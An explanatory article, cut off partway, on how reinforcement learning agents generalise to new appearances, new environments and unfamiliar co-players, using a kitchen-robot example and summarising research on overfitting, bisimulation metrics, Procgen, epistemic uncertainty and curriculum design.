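# Generalisation to unseen co-players in multi-agent learning, and how it differs from generalisation across environments and representations

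## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. An agent generalises when it does well in circumstances that its training did not include. These circumstances can be new in different ways. A kitchen robot may face a kitchen in unfamiliar colours, a kitchen with an unfamiliar floor plan, or a familiar kitchen with a stranger in it. Researchers who train agents to work or compete with others often treat dealing with strangers as a separate problem. Judging whether it is also the hardest of the three requires some definitions.

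### One agent, then several

Suppose the robot earns a point for every soup it delivers. At each time step the kitchen is in some *state*: where the robot stands, what it holds, what is in the pots. The robot chooses an *action*, such as stepping left or dropping an onion into a pot. The kitchen then passes to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, a number, which here is one if a soup has just gone out and zero otherwise. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing, which gives each available action a probability in every state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward from that run. Researchers usually discount the total, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) do in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

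return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because chance affects what happens, the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Which behaviour is best depends on that definition. In an example from the textbook, a Mars rover can return to base down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or wrecking itself (−10), or it can take a slower route with a smaller risk of getting stuck. With γ = 0.95, the slow route is best and is worth 4.1 on average. With γ = 0.5, the slope is best and is worth 0 on average. An agent can therefore be said to perform or generalise well only by a stated measure.

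A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a single agent's task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how one state follows another. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The agent may not see the full state. A robot in a kitchen, for example, may have to act on an *observation*, such as a camera image of part of the room.

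When a second cook joins the kitchen, what happens next depends on what both cooks do. A *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game, models this situation. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process. The agents' rewards may be identical, as when both cooks earn a point per soup, or directly opposed, as in chess, or anything in between.

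The second cook also changes what it means for a policy to be good, because the robot's score now depends on the other cook's policy as well as on its own policy and the kitchen. Let J(π, σ) be the expected return of policy π when the co-player, meaning the other agent in the environment, follows policy σ. A *best response* to σ is a policy π that maximises J(π, σ). An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself, or with agents that learn alongside it.

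Albrecht and colleagues describe a coordination game that gives a simple example. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Each agent's best response is to match the other's choice, so both matched pairs are equilibria. Each pair is also a *convention*, an arbitrary but workable way of coordinating. In a kitchen, A might stand for walking clockwise round the central counter and B for walking anticlockwise. A pair of robots that learns through self-play can settle on either one and score 10. If separate training runs settle on A or B with equal probability, two robots from different runs will match half the time and score 5 on average, although each scored 10 with its own partner.

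### Why agents were tested where they trained

For decades, researchers mostly tested reinforcement learning agents in the same environment they had trained in. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, researchers normally hold some examples back for testing. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains why reinforcement learning developed a different habit. An agent's actions determine what data it sees, so there is no fixed data set to split. Researchers also usually have a simulator that can generate as much fresh data as they want, which does protect against fitting chance features of one sample.

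It does not protect against fitting one particular environment. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem with a well-known solution. A program that stores the solution and learns nothing will beat every program that learns. Their remedy was to draw test environments at random from a distribution, so that nobody could know in advance which one the agent would face.

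Generalisation became a more pressing concern with deep neural networks, because they can memorise a great deal. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a simulator is a finite program whose only source of noise is a random seed. If the seed is fixed, an agent given enough data will have seen all the noise, and memorisation becomes inevitable. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, complained that the field tends to "train on the test set".

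A held-out test reveals such memorisation, which training scores alone would not show. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game called CoinRun, in which a program generates each level from a numbered seed. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and those trained on 16,000 still overfitted noticeably.

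The usual measure of the loss is the *generalisation gap*. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

gap(π) = R(π, training) − R(π, test)

where R is the expected return of policy π, averaged over the training conditions or over the held-out ones. If a robot delivers 20 soups an hour in the kitchens it trained in and 5 in new ones, its gap is 15. The measure has a well-known flaw: a robot that wanders at random and delivers nothing anywhere has a gap of zero. The test conditions may also happen to be easier than the training conditions, which shrinks the gap without any credit to the agent. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score and never in place of it. Their advice matters even more with co-players, because a highly skilled new partner can lift the score of a robot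 that coordinates badly.

Held-out tests also differ in how much learning they permit. In a *zero-shot* test, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues used, the agent gets no further training and no advance data from the test conditions, though a policy with a memory can still adjust to what it sees during an episode. Other tests allow further training. Nichol and colleagues used levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games and gave each algorithm a million time steps on every test level, or about eighteen and a half hours of play. This kind of test measures how much of a head start earlier training provides. One standard algorithm averaged 1,489 points when it began each test level from scratch, and 3,128 when it began with a policy trained on the other levels.

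Tests with new co-players can measure immediate performance or adaptation. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes agents that model their teammates, and includes separate scores for immediate coordination with unseen partners and for improvement after a few interactions. Which of the two matters depends on the use. A household robot, for example, would be of little use if it needed a million time steps to adapt to each guest.

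### Three ways for a kitchen to be new

The cooking robot example closely resembles Overcooked, a research environment that greatly simplifies a video game, with two cooks in a small grid of counters, pots and serving stations. In the variant that McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) used in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. A robot might train in one such kitchen with one partner until the two work together smoothly.

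*Representation-level generalisation* is the ability to carry what was learned in one situation over to another that looks different but calls for the same behaviour. For example, if someone repaints a kitchen overnight, a robot's camera image changes, but the counters and pots are in the same places and the right action in every situation is the same. If the robot then fails, it had tied its behaviour to the colours. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stack blocks and then meets blocks of a new colour. The colour doesn't affect the physics.

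Next, a builder moves the stove to the opposite wall and puts a counter across the robot's usual path. The old behaviour no longer works, and the robot has to find a new route. *Environment generalisation* is success in environments that were absent from training, whether the layout, the dynamics or the task is new. Researchers often describe the family of possible kitchens as a contextual Markov decision process, in which a "context" determines the kitchen for each episode.

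Finally, the kitchen returns to its original layout and paint, but a different person is at the stove. This person may walk round the counter the other way, wait for the robot to bring the dishes, or guard the pot. A best response to the old partner may be a poor response to this one. Success with co-players who were not present in training is *co-player generalisation*. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) call it social generalisation in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Their test suite isolates it by letting agents train in the physical setting for as long as their designers like, then introducing unfamiliar individuals at test time.

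| Kind of generalisation | What changes | What stays fixed | What a test holds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation-level (the repainted kitchen) | How the kitchen looks | Layout, rules, co-player, and the right action in each situation | Colours, textures, camera angles |
| Environment (the new layout) | Layout, dynamics or task | The co-player, and whatever the kitchens have in common | Whole kitchens |
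| Co-player (the new person at the stove) | The other cook's policy | Appearance, layout, rules and task | Partners or opponents |

In practice, the cases in the table can overlap. A new layout nearly always looks new as well, so experimenters have to separate the two deliberately. Nichol and colleagues did this by building their test set mostly from objects and textures that also occur in the training levels, in new arrangements. A new partner can also lead to scenes the robot hasn't seen before. If the old partner always filled the pots promptly, the robot may never have seen a half-full pot at the end of an episode, and some of its difficulty with the new partner may come from the unfamiliar scene.

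Co-players can also be more or less unfamiliar. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) distinguishes "weak" generalisation, to new pairings of agents that all appeared in training, from "strong" generalisation, to agents that did not appear in training. Some unseen partners are also more unfamiliar than others. McKee and colleagues use *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training populations play together. These agents have never met, but they may have learned by the same algorithm. A human partner differs much more from anything the agent encountered in training.

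### Distinct, and harder?

Agents are known to fail with unfamiliar co-players. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents which learn independently, each treating the others as part of its environment, can overfit to the others' policies. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports the same in cooperative tasks and concludes that training with several agents "adds another dimension to the generalization problem". Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, still describe existing methods as producing brittle policies that fail with new partners.

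Agents also fail in new layouts, so their failures with unfamiliar co-players are not enough to show that co-player generalisation is distinct and harder. Whether it is distinct and whether it is harder are separate questions that can have different answers.

An unfamiliar co-player may pose a different kind of problem from an unfamiliar environment. Kirk and colleagues note that one could model co-players as part of the environment's dynamics, which makes a new partner mathematically just another new environment. In practice, they add, researchers approach the two quite differently and exploit the fact that the variation comes from other agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct while their policies are frozen, but incorrect while everyone is learning at once. Whether a new co-player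 poses a different kind of problem may therefore depend on whether it is still learning.

Another question is whether generalising to new partners is more difficult than generalising to new environments. This is hard to answer because the two kinds of change are hard to measure on a common scale. In the cooking game Overcooked, a new kitchen can differ from the old one by a single tile or in every respect, and a new partner can differ by one habit or by all of them. If the performance gap is 15 soups with new layouts in one experiment and 10 with new partners in another, the difference may only reflect how much each experimenter changed. Varying both within the same game allows a better comparison, but few researchers have tried it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked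 to study zero-shot coordination, in which an agent cooperates with an independently trained partner without joint practice. Almost all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen.

Whether strangers pose a different kind of problem from new environments and whether they pose a harder one are separate questions. Strangers might pose a distinct but fairly easy problem, for example because only a handful of habits matter in a given kitchen. Or a stranger might formally be just another environment and still be harder to generalise to, because people can behave in far more ways than a kitchen can be arranged.

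## How does an agent treat situations that look different as the same?

Modern agents use *function approximation*, in which a formula or neural network with a limited set of adjustable numbers, the weights, produces the estimates for all situations. Learning in one situation changes the weights, and so changes the estimates for other situations too. This makes generalisation possible, whereas a robot that kept a separate table entry for every camera image would have to relearn its job whenever its surroundings were repainted. However, changing the shared weights can also make the estimates for some situations worse.

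### One update, three estimates

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Suppose a robot estimates it from two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if a soup is ready and 0 if not. The second, x₂, is 1 if a screen on the wall is green and 0 if not. The estimate is

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at zero. In the training kitchen, the screen turns green whenever a soup is ready. The robot meets a ready soup and a green screen, and goes on to earn a return of 10. A standard learning rule then changes each weight by the step size times the error times the feature. With a step size of 0.25 and an error of 10, each weight rises by 0.25 × 10 × 1 = 2.5.

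| State | x₁, x₂ | True value | Estimate after one update | Estimate after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup ready, screen green (the only one visited) | 1, 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Soup ready, screen off | 1, 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| No soup, screen green | 0, 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

The robot has never visited the second and third states, but its estimates for both have changed, improving in the second and worsening in the third. With repetition, the weights settle at 5 and 5, which gives a perfect estimate in the training kitchen and wrong ones elsewhere. Weights of 10 and 0 would be right everywhere, but the robot can't learn this from the training kitchen, where any two weights that add up to 10 fit equally well. Some experience of a green screen with no soup would let it learn the right weights.

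The robot's features don't include wall colour, so everything it learns in a white kitchen carries over to a blue one. An agent that works from camera images has the colour in its input and has to learn to ignore it.

### Learning from the scoreboard

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied cues like the green screen. They use *observational overfitting* to mean an agent's overfitting to properties of its observations that are irrelevant to how the environment works. For their first example, they trained agents on 47 levels of the Sonic games that Nichol and colleagues had used, with rewards for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these change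 as the character advances, so they correlate with progress.

Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use them and found that the explanations are often unfalsifiable and can be highly subjective. But Song and colleagues also tested the scoreboard's influence directly. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. A gain of 8 to 11 per cent is modest, but the clouds were still visible and the test levels also had new layouts.

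Song and colleagues studied the effect without new layouts by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the agent observed. Each observation had two parts, both computed from the true state. The first part used the same formula in every level, while the second used a new random formula in each. Within one level, the agent could act well using either part, but only the first helped in the next level. In a simple control problem with a linear policy, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the second part. For a one-step version, they proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, can't remove the agent's reliance on the second part. The same happens in the kitchen example, where w₂ stays at 5 however long the robot trains.

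More recent agents still have this weakness. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a simple platform game in which they can change one aspect of the picture at a time while the physics and rewards stay the same. They trained a standard algorithm on one version of the picture and tested it on another, for 34 such pairs. The share of attempts in which the agent completed the level fell as follows:

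| What changed in the picture | Success, training version | Success, test version |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Filters (such as brightness or hue) | 0.83 | 0.11 |

These figures show the agents at their best, because they use the highest score each run reached during training. Even so, with a filter over the picture, the trained agents completed the level far less often than a policy that ignores the screen and always presses "right" and "jump", which succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

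Cherepanov and colleagues also prove a result that explains what goes wrong. The state determines the picture and the picture determines the action, so the renderer and the agent together form a policy that maps states to actions. A new renderer changes only that combined policy. Repainting the kitchen therefore has exactly the same effect on the score as keeping the old paint and giving the robot a different, usually worse, policy.

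### When are two states the same?

An agent that ignored everything irrelevant would avoid these failures, but this requires a definition of "irrelevant". A *state abstraction* sorts states into groups and treats each group as a single state. The best-known standard for grouping states without losing relevant information is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Although this definition refers to itself, one can find the groups by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups until both conditions hold within every group.

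Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, pointed out that this standard is too strict. If two stoves burn the soup with probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101, they are not bisimilar, though for practical purposes they are the same. Their remedy was a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as states come to differ. With the weights that researchers now commonly use, it is

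d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, γ is the discount factor, and maxₐ takes the largest total over all actions. W is the *Wasserstein* or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the possible next states, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance d between the states it moves between. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

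For example, suppose a pot is on one of two stoves and the robot can only wait. On the old stove, the soup turns out good with probability 0.9 and burnt with probability 0.1. On the new stove, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. At the next step the robot serves the soup, earning 1 if it is good and 0 if it is burnt, and the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9.

- *Good soup and burnt soup.* The rewards differ by 1 and both states lead to the same ending, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
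- *Old stove and new stove.* Waiting earns nothing on either, so the rewards don't differ. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.2 of the probability from "good" to "burnt", at a cost of 1 per unit. The distance is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18.

The old stove is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the robot and the new one 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, a difference of 0.18. With these weights, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values, and here the distance is also 0.18. Painting the wall behind the old stove changes every pixel of the wall but none of the rewards or probabilities, so the distance between the painted and unpainted versions is zero.

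This is the definition that representation-level generalisation needs, but it is hard to use. Calculating it exactly requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have, and the amount of computation grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states. The definition also takes a maximum over actions, so two states can count as far apart because of an action that no sensible agent would take.

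### Approximating the distance, or skipping it

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) approximated the distance with an *encoder*, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, or code. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), compares pairs of experiences during training and adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference in rewards plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. It considers only the actions the agent took, which avoids the maximum over actions. In tests with natural videos playing behind simulated robots, DBC was much more robust than methods that learn by reconstructing the whole image.

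In *data augmentation*, the designer alters the training images, for instance by shifting their colours or covering patches, and trains the agent to respond to each altered image as it did to the original. This treats the distance between the two images as zero, so the designer doesn't need a way to measure it. In the kitchen example, one could add copies of the visited state with the screen blacked out and the same return of 10. The only weights that fit both versions are the correct ones, 10 and 0.

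But the designer has to know which details are irrelevant. Cherepanov and colleagues tried augmentation on their eight hardest cases. Altering colours and covering patches of the image helped in seven of them, though large gaps remained. When they randomly cropped and resized the image, the agent failed to learn the game at all. They attribute this to the loss of exact screen positions, which a player needs to judge a cliff edge or time a jump. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, notes that much of this research has stayed in simulation.

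Another approach is to train the encoder to make predictions. If a code is enough to predict the reward and the next code, it satisfies the two conditions of bisimulation, with no need to measure a distance. Predicting the next code is called *self-prediction*.

Much of the benefit attributed to the distances may have come from self-prediction. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five distance-based methods in 370 task configurations, and DBC did worst overall. Most of these methods train on several objectives at once, so Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders on the distance objective alone. These encoders filtered out some of the noise, but less than encoders trained by self-prediction, and adding the distance objective to self-prediction generally did not improve results further. Layer normalisation, a simple rescaling of the codes,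 often mattered more. In one hard task, it raised the score of a method with no distance objective from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

Luo and colleagues also cast doubt on a test used in many earlier papers, in which greyscale videos play behind the robot. They found these videos barely harder than a plain background. Unfamiliar colour videos were considerably harder, and every method struggled with unfamiliar still images.

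*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair the bisimulation distance by redefining the difference in rewards and letting the weight on that difference change during training. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps bisimulation as the goal but drops the distance. It trains an encoder alongside a rival network that receives the agent's full history. If the rival predicts the encoder's next code better than a prediction from the current code alone, the encoder has discarded something that matters. A limit on how much the code can hold pushes the encoder to discard what doesn't matter.

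On six control tasks with background videos that the agents had not seen in training, this method averaged 701 points without augmentation. The next-best method scored 599, and DBC scored 68. Without the rival network, the method still scored 606, so that network accounts for only part of its success. When Freed and colleagues went back to reconstructing images, the score fell to 417.

However, a representation that leaves out irrelevant details doesn't always bring a higher score. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of varied indoor scenes, Freed and colleagues looked at which situations each encoder placed close together. With their method, 8 per cent of a situation's nearest neighbours had the same background, against 41 per cent with DreamerV3, a leading method that reconstructs images. Yet DreamerV3 lifted the cube just as well with about three times as many learned parameters,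 apparently because a large enough network can represent the background and still learn the task.

An encoder trained with bisimulation keeps only the information that affects one particular reward, so it has to learn again when the reward changes. For example, a robot that has learned to ignore the colour of walls is badly prepared for a job painting them. A discarded detail can also become relevant when the agent meets a new co-player.

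Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that some failures in new environments come from the learning objective itself, and that no choice of representation can fully remove them.

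## How does a single agent cope with an environment it has never seen?

A kitchen robot that ignores irrelevant details such as paint colour and notices everything relevant can still fail when someone moves the stove. Whether we can expect it to cope depends on which kitchens it trained in, which ones it may encounter later, and what they have in common.

### A family of environments

A *contextual Markov decision process*, or contextual MDP, is a family of environments in which a *context*, written c, specifies one member. The context is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays the same until the episode ends. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can affect where the agent starts, what its actions do, what earns a reward and what the agent observes, but not which actions are available. For the kitchen robot, c could be the floor plan and, in principle, also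 describe the other cook. The agent may or may not observe the context. For example, a robot can see where the stove is but not how slippery the floor is.

*Zero-shot policy transfer* is the problem of learning in one set of contexts and then performing in another. The agent practises in the training contexts for a fixed number of steps. Its goal is a policy π with the highest possible value of

R(π, test) = the average of R(π, c) over the test contexts

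where R(π, c) is the expected return in context c.

The test contexts may come from the same distribution as the training contexts, as when the robot trains on 200 random floor plans generated by a program and then faces new ones from the same program. They come from a different distribution if the robot trains in a simulator and then works in a real kitchen. When the context is a number, one can also distinguish *interpolation* from *extrapolation*. A robot that has practised with loads of 1, 3 and 5 kilograms interpolates when it carries 4 kilograms and extrapolates when it carries 8.

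No method can succeed in every family of environments. Kirk and colleagues note that one can easily design a family where generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge of the new contexts. For instance, the designer could reverse the effect of every action in the test contexts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, for some families, no learner can find the best policy for each environment zero-shot. Success therefore depends on something the training and test environments share.

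### How many levels does it take?

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how much training variety an agent needs. The character starts at the far left of each level and the only coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, so an agent's score is simply the percentage of levels it completes. The overfitting described earlier, which was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels, occurred with a small neural network. A larger one did much better:

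| Training levels | Small network: training / unseen levels | Larger network: training / unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |

When trained on 100 levels, the larger network did no better on unseen levels than the small one, but after training on 16,000 its generalisation gap had almost disappeared. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents with the larger network and a memory trained on 16,000 mazes and completed 99 per cent of them, but only 87 per cent of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

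Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, together called Procgen. They found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. They attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum.

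They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many classic video games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen became a standard test, usually with 200 training levels per game. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on eight of the games with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared them with a policy that presses buttons at random. In Heist, the agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, while random play averaged 3.15. Training for three times as long raised their score on the training levels well above chance but did not improve their score on unseen ones.

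The result can also depend on whether the tester draws each action at random according to the agent's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. On unseen levels of Miner, the same trained agents averaged 5.93 with the first method and 0.60 with the second. Random play averaged 1.17, so the second method made the agents look worse than chance. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on unseen levels used the first method, nine of them without specifying it in the test code. He doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, and his own agents had less training than is usual.

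Cobbe and colleagues had already found in CoinRun that making agents act more randomly during training improved their results on unseen levels more than any of the techniques borrowed from supervised learning. This seems odd at first, because the best policy for a fully observed environment never needs to be random.

### Why a visible environment becomes partly hidden

Ghosh and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters and feed them. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map showing exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot reads the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. If it reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo to look through the windows,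 but training gave it no reason to do so.

The map is in full view and identifies the right enclosure, so in formal terms nothing about the zoo is hidden. What the robot lacks is a reliable rule for reading maps, because a limited number of training zoos is compatible with many such rules. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the full state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The argument has four steps:

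1. The training contexts are evidence, D, about the environment. Many possible environments fit this evidence equally well and differ only in contexts that the agent has not seen.
2. Together with some prior assumptions, the evidence gives each possible environment M a probability, P(M | D).
3. From the agent's point of view, a test episode is like one in which chance picks an environment M with these probabilities and keeps it for the whole episode, without revealing which one it picked.
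4. The identity of M is therefore a hidden part of the state, even if the agent would see everything relevant in each possible environment.

If the prior assumptions are right, the expected return at test time is

Σ P(M | D) · J(π, M)

where the sum runs over all possible environments and J(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in M. The policy that maximises this sum generalises best. It can differ from the best policy for every single environment in the sum. Whichever rule for reading maps is correct, following it would beat looking through the windows, but the robot doesn't know which rule that is.

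A second example shows why randomness can help. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and must guess again on the same picture, while a correct guess ends the episode. When the trained agent got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same answer indefinitely, because its policy chose each action from the current observation alone and the picture had not changed.

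Suppose the evidence from training makes a new picture a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. Three policies would then do as follows:

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | No limit, because in 40 per cent of cases the agent never gets it right |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
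| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

All three policies are right the first time on the training pictures, where the agent is certain of the label, so the training score gives no reason to prefer the third. Working by elimination requires remembering earlier guesses. An agent without a memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

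The same reasoning may explain Miner. Keshari suggests that an agent which always takes its most probable action can repeat a failing move forever, while a more random agent would eventually reach the goal by chance, though he did not isolate this cause. But adding randomness isn't a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. An agent should go straight to the exit in a maze like those it trained on, and wander only in mazes it doesn't know how to solve.

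Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy that keeps available any action at least one of the four favours. On unseen levels, LEEP beat PPO in three of the four Procgen games they tried, including Heist, and matched it in the fourth. When they reduced the training set to 50 mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than an untrained network's, a decline that LEEP avoided. They acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the evidence.

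### Choosing what to train on

Training in more environments reduces the agent's remaining uncertainty, and a program can generate new kitchens as easily as new platform levels. Training on randomly generated environments is called *domain randomisation*. However, many random levels teach the agent little, because it has already mastered them or because they are impossible to complete.

In *unsupervised environment design*, a second algorithm, the teacher, chooses the levels on which the agent, or student, trains. A teacher that simply looked for the student's lowest scores would produce impossible levels. Many teachers therefore look for high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return and the student's own:

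regret(π, c) = R(best policy for c, c) − R(π, c)

Suppose a robot delivers 19 soups in an open kitchen where 20 are possible, 5 in a cramped kitchen where 15 are possible, and none in a kitchen whose stove is behind a wall. Its regret is 1, 10 and 0, so the teacher chooses the cramped kitchen. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomisation is a case of this scheme in which the teacher values all levels equally.

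However, the teacher usually doesn't know the best achievable return, so existing methods use substitutes, which *TRACED* (2025) describes. One measures how far the student's results exceed its own predictions during an episode, since a large gap suggests that the student still has something to learn there. Prioritised level replay uses estimates of this kind to decide which randomly generated levels the student should revisit. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to hard levels, on the assumption that a slightly altered level will have similar regret. This helps because, as *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains, replay alone is limited to levels that the random generator happens to produce, which is inefficient when levels can vary in many ways.

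In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing substitutes for regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They proposed a better estimate of regret and a way to give the teacher more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Together these consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. Another option, used in *Dreaming in Code*, is to drop regret and choose levels that the student solves only sometimes.

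Sometimes a designer has only a few training contexts and no generator. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a way to add more when the context is a physical quantity such as a weight. If the designer knows how a small change in weight affects the result of an action, they can calculate what the agent's recorded experience would have looked like with a slightly heavier load, and train on that as well. The calculation assumes the effect is linear, so it applies only to contexts close to the original.

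Exploring its training environments for longer can also help an agent cope with new ones. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) trained agents from 40 starting situations in small grids divided into four rooms, and varied how long the agents kept trying random actions. The agents' training scores hardly changed, but those that explored for longer did better both from new starting points in familiar layouts and in layouts they had never seen.

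The second result is harder to explain, since exploring old layouts doesn't show the agent new ones. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of four training tasks has a different background colour and starts the agent in a different arm. An agent that always heads straight for the goal sees each colour with only one direction of movement, so it can learn to choose its direction by colour, just as the robot in the earlier example learned to rely on a green screen. If it first wanders into the other arms, it sees every colour with every direction, and colour no longer predicts the right move. Agents trained this way did significantly better when the background had a new colour.

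In Procgen, the same method appeared to help in three games and hurt slightly in two, with no significant difference in the other eleven. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent did not find enough new situations in those larger games.

### Working out the context on the spot

No matter how varied its training, an agent may still have to work out during an episode what kind of environment it is in. For instance, a robot that can't weigh its load can infer the weight from how its arm responds. One way to do this is with an encoder that turns the agent's recent states, actions and next states into a code, which the policy takes as input along with the current observation.

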